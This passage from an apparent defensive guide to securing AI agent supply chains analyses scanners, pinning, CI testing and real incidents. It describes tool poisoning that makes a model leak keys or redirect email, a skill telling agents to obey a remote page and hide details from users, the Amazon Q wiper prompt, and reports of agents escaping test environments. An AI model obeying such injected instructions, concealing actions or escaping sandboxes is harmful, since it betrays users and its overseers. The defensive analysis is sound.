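More than half of the skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test were malicious, so 69% of the alarms from Cisco's scanner were correct. In a real registry, malicious skills are much rarer. If a share *p* of skills is malicious, and the scanner has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, then:

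share of alarms that are correct = (*p* × *r*) ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious. A scanner with 91% recall flags 91 of the 100 malicious skills. With a 55% false positive rate, it also flags 5,445 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 91 of the 5,536 skills it flags, or 1.6%, are malicious.

| Scanner and setting | Alarms per 10,000 skills | Alarms that are correct | Malicious share of unflagged skills |
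|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, any alert | 5,536 | 1.6% | 0.20% |
| Cisco, high severity, instruction file only | 86 | 7.5% | 0.94% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 910 | 9.3% | 0.17% |

The strict setting produces few alarms, but passing it is very weak evidence that a skill is safe, because it lowers the chance that the skill is malicious only from 1% to 0.94%. Passing the sensitive setting lowers that chance to a fifth of the original 1%, but this setting flags more than half the catalogue. The sandbox system looks best, but its false positive rate is based on only 60 skills, five of which it wrongly flagged. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 18%, so the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from about 5% to more than 20%.

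The 1% rate is an assumption. ClawHub's automated review classified 0.3% of skills as malicious, and at that rate only about 0.5% of the sensitive scanner's alarms would be correct.

### What to use a scanner for

A scanner is useful for deciding what a person should read first and most closely. The sensitive setting suits the retailer better than a registry. With ten skills, the retailer can expect five or six alarms, nearly all false, which would take about an hour to review at ten minutes each. A registry of 60,000 skills would get about 33,000 alarms. A cheap second check makes sense for a registry, and Holzbauer and colleagues' repository check cost about one US cent per skill, or less with caching.

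The reviewer should read the lines that each alarm flags and ask whether the skill needs that behaviour for its stated purpose. A skill for handling damaged goods may need to read an order, but it has no reason to download a program. The retailer should scan the whole folder, including scripts, and record the scanner's version, model and threshold with the result. Running the scanner on skills that staff have already read carefully would show how many false alarms to expect.

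The other good use of scanners is detecting known malware. If several antivirus engines recognise a bundled file, the retailer should stop the installation until someone has explained the match. A single engine's detection is weaker evidence. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, only about half of VirusTotal's flags were on skills that people thought needed review.

A clean scan should never count as final approval. Attackers can run an open-source scanner on their own skill and rewrite it until the alerts stop, and a later section describes a fake skill that passed several scanners. Requiring scanners to agree before a skill is rejected would let more malicious skills through, because scanners rarely flag the same skill. The person who approves a skill still has to read it and complete the other intake checks.

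## Attack demonstrations: how pinning works and how it has failed

Pinning is supposed to prevent rug pulls. Researchers demonstrated rug pulls on agents in April 2025, and in 2026 they found ways to bypass pins that teams had set correctly.

### The first rug pulls

Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). It connected the code editor Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's definition instructed the model to read a configuration file and a private login key, and to pass their contents in a spare parameter. The model did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid the key.

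In a second test, Cursor was also connected to a trusted server that sends email. The adding tool's definition contained a false rule that all email had to go to a different address, and the agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Loading the malicious tool's definition was enough to cause this, even if the agent never called the tool. Invariant calls this shadowing. It matters to the retailer because its agent loads the email server's definitions alongside those of a tool that pays refunds. But the retailer's client sets the recipient itself and the refund handler enforces its own limits, so a poisoned definition couldn't change the recipient or the limits.

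A careful reader could have spotted both these definitions before approving them. A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described a server that offered a harmless "fact of the day" tool when the user approved it, then changed the definition the second time it started. The new definition got the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger through the user's own account. Some clients displayed the first definition but did not tell users about changes. Sandboxing the server would not have helped, since it only supplied text.

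Invariant Labs recommended that clients pin each server's version and check a hash of its tool definitions. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, agreed that clients can prevent this kind of rug pull by showing users the definitions and alerting them to any change, but he had no such remedy for prompt injection in general. Invariant's follow-up demonstrated an attack that pinning cannot stop, in which an ordinary WhatsApp message with injected text got the agent to leak the user's contacts with no malicious server installed.

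The demonstrations include no success rates, and Invariant had a product to sell. But Invariant published the definitions, so others could repeat the tests. Seven months later, Cursor still failed all four of Huang and colleagues' tests.

### What each pin fixes

| What the team pins | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact package version | The release that the installer asks for | The package's own dependencies |
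| Lockfile with digests | The content of every package listed | Anything the code downloads as it installs or runs |
| Container digest | The program and its system libraries | Settings supplied at start; later downloads |
| Git commit | Every file in one snapshot of a repository | Packages and web pages that the files refer to |
| Hash of tool definitions | The text the model reads about each tool | The handler's code and the results it returns |
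| Host of a remote server | The address the client connects to | Everything running behind that address |

The retailer installs its ticket connector, a plugin, on its own machines. If the configuration specifies the latest version, the next installation may fetch whatever the plugin's owner has just published. Specifying version 2.4.1 prevents this. But version 2.4.1 may allow any recent release of 40 other packages, its transitive dependencies. This is one way reinstalling the same version can change a tool's behaviour. Chen and colleagues saw such a change with three tools.

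A lockfile lists every package in the dependency tree, direct or transitive, with its exact version and digest. The installer computes the digest of each download and stops if it differs from the one in the lockfile. Some commands can update the lockfile, so the build has to use one that installs only the versions already listed (for npm, `npm ci`). A lockfile in the connector's repository usually has no effect on people who install the published package, so the retailer has to keep its own lockfile.

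Coding agents add a further problem: they can install packages as they work, and a lockfile written beforehand will not list the ones they pick. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* warns that a plugin can steer which packages an agent chooses.

A container tag such as `2.4` or a Git branch such as `main` can later point to different content, whereas a digest or commit hash is computed from the content itself. In an example from Red Hat (2026), a project refers to an automated build step by branch, so each run executes whatever the branch contains at that moment.

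*MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows Claude fetching the tool definitions again each time it starts, so the intake procedure requires a hash check at every load. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, says a server can also announce a changed tool list while it is in use, so the check must run whenever that happens too.

Even a perfect check of the definitions cannot verify a remote server's code. If the email provider changes its handler to keep a copy of every message, the name, description and schema stay the same, the hash matches, and customers still get their emails. As Red Hat points out, such a change needs no commit, so it triggers no review or automated test. Fixing the host name and checking its certificate proves only that the client has reached whoever controls that name. If the provider offers its server as a container, the retailer can run a pinned copy itself.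 Otherwise it can only limit what it sends, as at intake.

### Signatures and provenance records

A digest shows that content is unchanged, but not who produced it. To show that, the publisher signs the digest with a private key, and the installer checks the signature with the matching public key. Signatures are most useful during an update, when the digest changes and the retailer wants to know whether the new release comes from the same publisher. They don't show that the release is safe, since a hostile owner, or an intruder with the owner's key, can sign anything.

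A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository, commit and build process produced a package. It connects the package to source code that a reviewer can read. Without one, the code in the package could differ from the code on GitHub. The check must specify the expected repository, because an attacker can easily get a valid record for their own.

npm's trusted publishing builds on the same connection. The registry accepts releases from a particular repository's build process, so the publisher has no long-lived password for anyone to steal. But The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that strangers could have hijacked these packages by reclaiming old repository names. GitHub now cancels a connection that nobody validates within 48 hours. The MCP registry listings that Li and Gao found open to takeover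 have the same weakness.

### Private mirrors and allowlists

A private mirror is a company's own store of approved packages. If build machines can reach the mirror but not the public registries, a new release cannot enter a build until someone copies it to the mirror, and an old one stays available after its owner deletes it from the public registry. The same restriction limits what a coding agent can install on its own. These protections do not extend to remote services, which a mirror cannot store.

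An allowlist names the components that a client may load. Each entry should include a digest or commit, since a name alone admits whatever the owner publishes next. The list also has to cover every way a component can reach the client. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a shared standard for packaging skills and MCP servers as a single plugin. In November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, GitHub let administrators require Copilot's skills, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run at set points) to come through plugins. Administrators then have one list to control, but its reliability still depends on the pins in it.

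### A reviewed skill with a changeable link

In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment in which pinning the reviewed file would have made no difference. Its researchers wrote a skill called `brand-landingpage` for building a web page with Google's design tool Stitch after a short interview about the user's brand. Its instructions were to treat Stitch's online documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing, and not give the user the details. But the documentation link led to a site that AIR controlled, and AIR changed the page after the skill had passed review.

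*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the traces the experiment left on GitHub and separates them from AIR's own account. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the headline figure to AIR.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The skill file contained no malicious code and sent agents to an outside page for instructions | Hoppe read the file, which was still online in September |
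| The skill went through a review on GitHub | Hoppe traced the proposed change and its review |
| Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe | AIR's account |
| AIR changed the page after the scans | AIR's account |
| The new page collected only users' email addresses | AIR's account |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | AIR's own count |

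The verified part alone establishes the weakness. As Hoppe points out, an honest developer could have written every instruction in the file, and only the address was wrong. Scanning the file cannot reveal what the page will contain next week.

The number of agents is much less certain, because GitHub's records cannot show how many agents ran the skill. In June, AIR said that the skill had reached 26,000 agents. In September, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* made the stronger claim that the company had "seized control of over 26,000 agents". Collecting an email address shows that an agent followed outside instructions, but that is far less than controlling everything the agent can do.

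A link can also turn harmful without the skill's author intending it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found example web addresses in skills leading to scams. The redirects were cloaked, showing different content to different visitors, so a reviewer who opened the link might have seen nothing wrong. Criminals have since cloned skills and added malicious code to them later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

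*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) gives this problem its own category, covering scripts, settings and instructions that a skill fetches at run time, and rates the risk as medium. That seems too low for a skill that tells the agent to obey the fetched page. The retailer's reviewer should list every outside address in a skill and compare each with the vendor's own website. Any documentation the agent needs should go into the skill's folder, where the pin covers it, and the network should block the other addresses.

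### The 925 hijacked skills

AIR Security has also published a study called SkillJacking. In its summary, AIR writes that 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR does not say in that sentence who hijacked them. It says it "showed" the result, which may mean that its researchers took over the repositories as a demonstration or that they found them already taken over. Unless AIR clarifies this, the figures do not establish that criminals carried out 925 attacks or that 134,000 agents were victims.

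Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed to this weakness. A commit pin should protect people who use such skills, because a new owner cannot in practice produce different files with the same hash. This works only if the agent checks the hash.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

Four widely used coding agents did not check it. AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the vendors in June and published it on 17 September under the name Plugin4Shell.

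A marketplace entry gives the plugin's repository and, if the operator pins the plugin, the hash of the reviewed commit. To install the plugin, the agent asks Git to check out that commit, which copies its files into a folder. Git accepts several kinds of name here, so someone who controlled the repository could make the same request return different files. The agents did not check which commit they had received, so they installed the substitute and reported that they had installed the pinned commit.

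After the checkout, the agent should get the full hash of the commit now in the folder from Git, compare it with the full pin, and stop if the two differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes adding this missing check as a one-line fix.

An attacker must control the plugin's repository, whether as a dishonest author, through a stolen account or by taking over an abandoned project. The victim must also have a plugin from that repository. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the changed plugin can then install itself without anyone approving it.

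Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fixed version | What the vendor had published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Release notes that do not mention the fix |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | None reported | No changelog entry for such a check |
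| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned | Google was retiring the product for most users |

GitHub's documentation said that branch moves would not affect a pinned Copilot plugin, so an administrator who read it had good reason to trust the pin.

AIR has a commercial interest in these findings. Two weeks before publishing Plugin4Shell, it announced $50 million in funding for a firewall that vets skills, plugins and MCP servers (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). AIR also says that Plugin4Shell did not affect customers of its own marketplace and filter. OpenAI's public changelog supports the central finding for Codex, but the evidence for Anthropic's fix is a confirmation that AIR says it received. The "millions of agents affected" were exposed to the vulnerability, not necessarily attacked. AIR also calls this the first supply-chain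 vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, which is doubtful because Invariant's rug pulls came 17 months earlier.

AIR is right that a marketplace cannot fully repair the flaw, because the agent checks out the code. Restricting which code hosts a marketplace accepts would block one variant but not the one in Gemini CLI. A company can add its own check. After every installation, the retailer's build script can compute a digest of the plugin's folder and compare it with the release manifest, whatever the agent reports. The retailer can test this check by changing one file in a test copy and confirming that the build fails.

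### The cost of pinning

A pin blocks security fixes as well as harmful changes. The Amazon Q Developer flaws described earlier had no workaround, so a company that stayed on an old version remained vulnerable.

Claude Code's fix shows why it is risky to wait for a security announcement before upgrading. Version 2.1.179 fixed the flaw 93 days before AIR published it, but the nine release notes covered matters such as dropped connections and scrolling. A team that reviewed updates monthly would probably have installed it by mid-July without knowing why it mattered, while one that upgraded only for announced security fixes would have waited until September. Vulnerability scanners might not have helped even then, because many rely on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, and Digital Matters found none for this flaw.

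### Updating the email server

The email provider runs its own server, so the retailer cannot delay changes to the provider's code. The retailer can choose which definitions its agent loads, which address the client connects to and, if the provider offers numbered versions, which version to use.

1. Look for changes. On the first Monday of each month, the employee responsible for the server reads the provider's release notes and security notices and compares the current tool definitions with the stored text. A security notice or a changed hash starts the procedure the same day.
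2. Confirm the source. The employee repeats the owner check from the intake procedure. If the retailer runs any of the provider's software itself, the employee also verifies the signature and provenance record, compares the new lockfile with the old one, and copies the approved version into the mirror.
3. Read the differences. A new optional field needs as much attention as a new description. For example, a "blind copy" field would give customer data another way out, so the client should refuse to fill it.
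4. Test with a separate account that has no customer data. The test sends every email template to addresses the retailer owns, and someone checks the recipients, text and links. This cannot reveal a copy that the provider keeps.
5. Approve and record. A second person approves the update, and the new version, host and definition hash go into the release manifest in a single change.
6. Release it to a small share of sessions first. The team keeps the previous manifest so that it can go back, unless the old version has the flaw that the update fixes. The provider may also have withdrawn the old version, so the client needs to be able to hold emails in a queue while refunds continue.
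7. Keep to a deadline. The team installs fixes for serious flaws within two working days. Other updates wait at least a week after release, which gives other users time to discover a bad one, and go in at the next monthly review. If the team misses a deadline, the head of security either accepts the delay in writing or switches the tool off.

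## Case reports: supply-chain attacks on agent tools

Five attacks since July 2025 have left enough evidence to show whether the intake and update procedures would have worked. In two, the attacker impersonated a publisher, and in the other three, the malicious code came through the genuine publisher or marketplace.

### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

The Amazon Q Developer extension for the code editor VS Code is open source, so anyone can propose a change to it on GitHub. An automated AWS build ran code from these proposals while holding a GitHub token in its memory. AWS (2025) found that an attacker had used a proposed change to extract the token. The token was "inappropriately scoped", according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), and let the attacker write to the repository.

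Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the next steps through GitHub's public records. On 13 July the attacker added a file with a prompt that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Twenty minutes later the attacker changed the packaging script to copy this file into the extension, but only in production builds, so a test of any other build would have run without the prompt. AWS released the compromised extension as version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

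AWS removed the change the next day and released version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after 1.84.0. It acted on a report from security researchers, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). 404 Media made the attack public on 23 July in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, and AWS published its bulletin that evening.

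AWS found no damage to customers' systems. The injected code started when the editor loaded the extension, but a syntax error made its call to Amazon Q's command-line tool fail, according to INCIBE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). The attacker told 404 Media that the prompt was defective on purpose, as a warning, but the error could also have been an ordinary mistake. Reports often mentioned the extension's 964,000 installations, but that total covers every version since its launch.

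A read-only token would have stopped the attack because the attacker could not have used it to add code. Requiring a second person to approve every change might also have stopped it, but it is unclear how the malicious change reached the main branch. The attacker claimed to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter" after proposing a change in late June, but Zenity Labs found no activity by that account in the repository that month. The Stack reported that the technique lets an attacker erase the malicious proposal, and that AWS appeared to be deleting public traces of the incident.

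The underlying weakness remained after the incident. Wiz's *CodeBreach* explains that AWS's build service keeps GitHub credentials in memory by default, often with broad permissions. Wiz's researchers found a related vulnerability in the builds of other AWS repositories. AWS (2026) then audited all its open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it.

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

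Postmark sends email for other companies' software. It had published the code of its MCP server on GitHub but never on npm. The attacker, a developer, didn't have to break into anything to copy the code and publish it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`.

The first 15 versions were clean, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put a hidden recipient on every email the server sent. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, writes that the server had worked properly for months before that. But The Hacker News reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. All 15 clean versions therefore appeared within about two days, so the long version history was not evidence of long, safe use.

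Koi's automated monitoring flagged the change in behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies that people had already installed kept sending mail to the extra recipient.

Nobody has established how much email the attacker received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day but calls its figures guesses. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each handled 10 to 50 emails a day. The package had only 1,643 downloads in total, spread over 16 versions. One user can account for several downloads, and automated mirrors and scanners can account for many more.

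The retailer's owner check would have stopped this attack because the check starts from the provider's website, where Postmark lists its official tools, and the npm package was not listed. Reading the update would also have exposed the attack, since a single new line that adds a recipient is hard to miss. Checking the hash of the tool definitions would not have caught it, because only the handler changed.

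Two other controls would have failed. The extra copy went out through Postmark's own service, so a firewall that allowed connections only to Postmark would not have blocked it. A one-week delay before installing updates would have ended on 24 September, one day before Koi's report.

### Postman's MCP server, November 2025

Postman, an unrelated company with a similar name, makes tools for developing and testing APIs. Its MCP server on npm was genuine, but in November 2025 the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm infected it along with many other packages. Once the worm runs on a developer's machine, it steals credentials and publishes infected versions of the developer's npm packages.

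OSV's *Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists three infected versions, 2.4.10 to 2.4.12. These versions stole tokens and other credentials, posted them on GitHub, and could destroy the user's home directory.

Chehab (2025), in *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack*, gives Postman's timeline. The infected packages appeared at 9 p.m. Pacific time on 23 November. Postman noticed unusual activity in its npm account and had removed 13 packages by 2:11 a.m. The remaining four took longer because other public packages depended on them, but they were gone by 3:30 a.m., six and a half hours after the attack began.

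OSV published its entry about five hours later. A company that blocked only packages already on a public list of malware would have had no protection while the infected versions were available. The list also omitted version 2.4.12 until the next day.

Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*, counts 17 hijacked packages and writes that the worm could not reach customer data because Postman keeps its environments separate. NowSecure (2025), which tests the security of mobile apps, disclosed that infected Postman packages had compromised data from its own build systems. It later searched its access logs and found no unauthorised activity involving the exposed data. NowSecure is the only named victim in these five cases other than the companies whose tools or systems the attackers used, and it may have been infected by a package other than the MCP server.

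A publisher check would not have helped, because the publisher was who it appeared to be. A lockfile would have kept existing users on a clean version, and waiting even one day before installing a new release would have protected new users. Blocking outbound traffic would have helped less than usual, because the worm sent the stolen data to GitHub, which many build machines need to reach.

### The cloned Paperclip skills, July 2026

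Paperclip is a popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills. In July 2026, an attacker impersonated it on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign.

On 2 July the attacker registered a web address that differed from the expected one by one letter, set up a GitHub organisation with a similar name and copied Paperclip's whole repository into it. The skills appeared on skills.sh three days later, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide in seven places. In it, the attacker claimed that this copy was the only supported way to install Paperclip and directed agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. That program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent back what it found.

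The main file of each skill looked harmless. An agent opened the setup guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip, and some skills led it there through another skill. The attack exploited the normal practice of splitting a skill's instructions across several files so that the agent loads only what it needs.

The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days and were eighth on the registry's trending list on the first day. Zenity Labs found them on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in a sandbox to prepare for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, though copies may survive in other repositories and on users' machines.

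The same attacker also put two packages containing a similar credential stealer on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages. Defenders caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, probably in part because researchers and companies constantly scan new PyPI packages. The skills were also harder to detect because they contained only an instruction to fetch the stealer, not the stealer itself.

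The registry displayed more than 1.7 million installations across the family of skills. Zenity Labs warns that this is not the number of users, since one person may install several skills, and it does not know how many victims there were. The count is also suspect because one skill already showed 2,264 installations on the day the family first appeared in the registry's records, a high number for a three-day-old copy of someone else's project.

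The retailer would have found the real skills if it had started from Paperclip's own website. Reviewing the folder would also have prevented the attack, provided the reviewer opened every file. An agent restricted to approved addresses could not have downloaded the stealer. A week's delay would have been far too short.

### The tampered Claude Code extension, October 2026

The attack on Cursor involved more steps than any of the others. Cursor had shared records of past agent sessions with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models for it. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks exposed the access key to these records, and an attacker used it to copy them. The key could only read data, but a few of the records contained unredacted credentials. These gave the attacker access to Cursor's internal tools, which contained more credentials.

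The attacker used one of these to replace files in the cache that serves Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions. Users who requested certain versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension received a tampered copy. The marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, which had the genuine version throughout. Anthropic's systems were not involved.

Cursor's *Security notice* dates the exposure to 29 October, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The tampered extension collected details about the user's machine and tried to open a remote login for the attacker. On most machines the login failed because the extension lacked administrator rights, but the extension still left behind the attacker's key and scripts that kept running after the user removed it.

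Cursor had already detected the attacker through its monitoring but had not yet shut them out of the marketplace. It estimates that at most 5,000 users received the extension. Separately, the stolen session records exposed API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of customers. In its notice on 29 October, Cursor named one malicious version, 2.1.313, and said it had no evidence that other versions were affected. It added 2.1.312 in a fuller account two weeks later, so anyone who had checked only for 2.1.313 needed to check again.

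The extension had the right name and came from Cursor's usual marketplace, so checking the publisher would not have helped. Comparing its digest with the Open VSX copy's would have exposed it. Pinning the extension to a known digest would also have worked, as long as that digest came from somewhere other than the compromised cache.

How the attackers got in also matters to the retailer, because its own agent's logs are the same kind of record that Cursor lost. The retailer should remove credentials from each log before storing it, and check for them again before sharing the log with a supplier.

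### Other attacks in 2026

In an early wave of malware on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The attackers disguised them as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded users to run commands that stole passwords and wallet keys. All the skills used the same control server, so they were probably part of one campaign. Trend Micro describes a related skill that looked normal but contained instructions for the agent to install a "prerequisite", which led to a known password stealer for Macs.

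Open VSX, the clean source in the Cursor case, has also hosted impostor extensions. In June, Pluto Security (2026) reported a campaign that took legitimate extensions, including tools for Claude, Gemini and Cursor, added a small piece of code, and republished them from unrelated accounts. Many of the listings linked to the genuine project's repository as their source, so such a link is not evidence of who published a listing.

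OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-pg (npm)* (2026) describes an MCP package that collected the user's name, machine name and Git details and sent them to an outside address as soon as npm installed it. The attack did not require a model to read a tool definition or call a tool.

### Downloads, installations and victims

The figures in these reports measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully added together. The 964,000 for Amazon Q are installations of any version, the 1.7 million for the Paperclip skills are entries on a counter, and the 5,000 for Cursor are an upper limit on the people who received the bad file. Only Cursor's figure approximates the number of people exposed, and it comes from the company that suffered the breach.

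Five cases also don't give an attack rate, because nobody knows how many tool installations went well over the same period. Even a published rate can mislead. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. ClawHub's later automated review put the share at 0.3%. The two studies used different samples, dates and definitions, and a single campaign of 386 skills can change the rate substantially while a registry is small.

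The companies that discovered the attacks also have a commercial interest in publicizing them. Koi sells a product that blocks malicious packages, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells agent security and used the research to promote a scanning tool. Others could check the central facts in both cases, since Postmark confirmed the impersonation and Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, but the estimates of harm had no such confirmation. Security companies also search where their tools work, so they are probably more likely to find attacks on public packages than a hostile change inside a private remote server.

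### Which controls would have worked

The table is written from the perspective of a company that uses the tool, except for token scope, which mostly concerned the publisher. "Pinning" means the company had already pinned a clean version, and "delay" means waiting one week before installing anything new.

| Control | Amazon Q | postmark-mcp | Postman | Cloned skills | Claude Code copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
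| Publisher check | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pinning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code review | Yes, at AWS; hard for users | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it covers every file | Only against a genuine copy |
| Token scope | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Outbound network limits | No | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Delayed updates | Yes | No, by one day | Yes | No | Yes |

Pinning does best in the table partly because of how the table defines it. A company that first installed the Paperclip skills on 12 July and pinned them would have pinned the malware. Pinning protects existing users from a bad update, but new users depend on the publisher check and on someone reading the code.

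Delaying installation worked in the three cases where a genuine publisher or marketplace delivered the malicious version. AWS, Postman and Cursor each removed or replaced it within a day and a half, because they had people monitoring for problems and the power to act. The two impersonators had no honest owner to notice the change, and they stayed available for 8 and 22 days. The retailer could therefore keep its one-week wait for updates from publishers it has verified, and require a new component from anyone else to have been public for at least a month. Both waits rely on someone else examining the new version in the meantime, and an attacker who expects a wait can write code that stays inactive for longer.

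Narrow tokens reduce the damage in most of these cases but don't prevent the attack. A worm on a build machine can steal only the credentials it finds there, so it gets less from a machine with one short-lived token than from one with a developer's full set. Narrow tokens would not have helped with `postmark-mcp`, because the attacker needed only permission to send email, which the tool required for its legitimate job. The best remaining check in that case is to compare the email service's sending log with the retailer's own list of intended recipients. If the retailer had done this daily, it would have found the extra address within a day of the update.

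## Security tests in continuous integration: experiments and sample sizes

Reviewing and pinning an agent's parts doesn't show how the assembled agent behaves, so the retailer also needs tests. Continuous integration (CI) can run them whenever someone proposes a change. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance or other requirements beyond basic function. It also notes that there is no accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. The retailer can start by writing at least one test for every control in its threat table.

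### From cheap tests to costly ones

| Test | Example for the refund agent | When it runs | What a failure blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of handlers and permissions | A $201 refund goes to staff | Every change | The merge |
| Schema and definition diffs | The email tool has gained a "blind copy" field | Every change | The merge, until a reviewer approves the difference |
| Replayed incidents | The model once used an order number as a refund amount | Every change | The merge |
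| Prompt-injection cases | A ticket contains a fake message from the finance team | A short set when a prompt, model or tool changes; the full set nightly | The merge for the short set, the next release for the full set |
| Full runs in a sealed environment | The agent handles whole tickets with test accounts | Nightly and before a release | The release |

Unit tests call a handler directly, without a model. A correct handler passes every time, so one failure is enough to block the merge. For the refund handler, the tests should include five $200 requests on one order, two simultaneous requests, a negative amount and an order that belongs to someone else. A permission test uses a token like the agent's in the payment provider's test system to try something the token should not allow, such as changing a bank account.

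Diffs also take almost no compute. CI compares the current schemas, tool definitions and permissions with those in the release manifest and stops if any differ.

Prompt-injection tests need a live model. Each test should record both the model's tool call and any payment or email that resulted. A single payment above the limit, or for someone else's order, should block the merge, because the handler was supposed to make such payments impossible. If the handler rejects the request, the team only needs to track how often the model makes such requests.

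A full run tests the whole agent, from ticket to email. It uses test copies of the payment and email services, invented customers, and fake credentials that work nowhere else. The network blocks all other addresses, and the environment resets after each run so that notes the agent saves to memory in one test cannot affect the next. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, so the isolation must not depend on the agent's cooperation. After the run, the test checks the payment ledger and the outgoing mail, as Huo and colleagues recommend.

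Which tests can block a merge depends largely on how long they take to run. Maiorano (2026) reports in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* that 13 tests of a multi-agent marketing assistant took about a minute and 133 tests took about 13 minutes. Developers may put up with a 13-minute wait, but not with thousands of live runs, so those have to run overnight.

### Replaying recorded failures

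Rerunning an agent seldom reproduces an incident, because the model may answer differently and the order database has changed since. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision with its input and output. A developer can then take the results of some steps from the recording and run the others live, which the paper calls cut-point replay.

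One of their six incidents is the refund mistake in the table. To test for it, the retailer would run the current refund handler on the model's bad request from the recording. The test passes if the handler rejects the request. It can stop there without calling a model, so it is free and gives the same result every time.

In all six incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both the corrected code and harmless edits. Running the suite once took 3.6 milliseconds. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant, and the tests caught 51 of them. When they replayed every step from the recording, including the tool call, the tests caught none, because the altered code never ran.

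Of the 141 alterations that escaped, 110 either made no difference to how the recorded input was handled or affected code that input never reached. The other 31 changed only output that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but testing with a recorded request for $5,000 cannot show whether the handler stops one for $201. The retailer should add test values near each limit by hand.

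The six incidents were short, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests together. They also replaced the model with a fixed program, so they did not measure how well replay works with a real provider. More fundamentally, replay tests only the code around the model. After a change to the system prompt, the old recorded answer doesn't show how the model will respond, so the test needs a live model again. Recordings, like the agent's logs, also need redacting before anyone stores them.

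### Why one clean run proves little

If an agent fails a test in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it passes *n* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that obeys an instruction injected through a ticket half the time will therefore pass a single run of the test half the time.

The same formula shows how bad the agent could be after a series of clean runs. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a series would have only a 5% chance:

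upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

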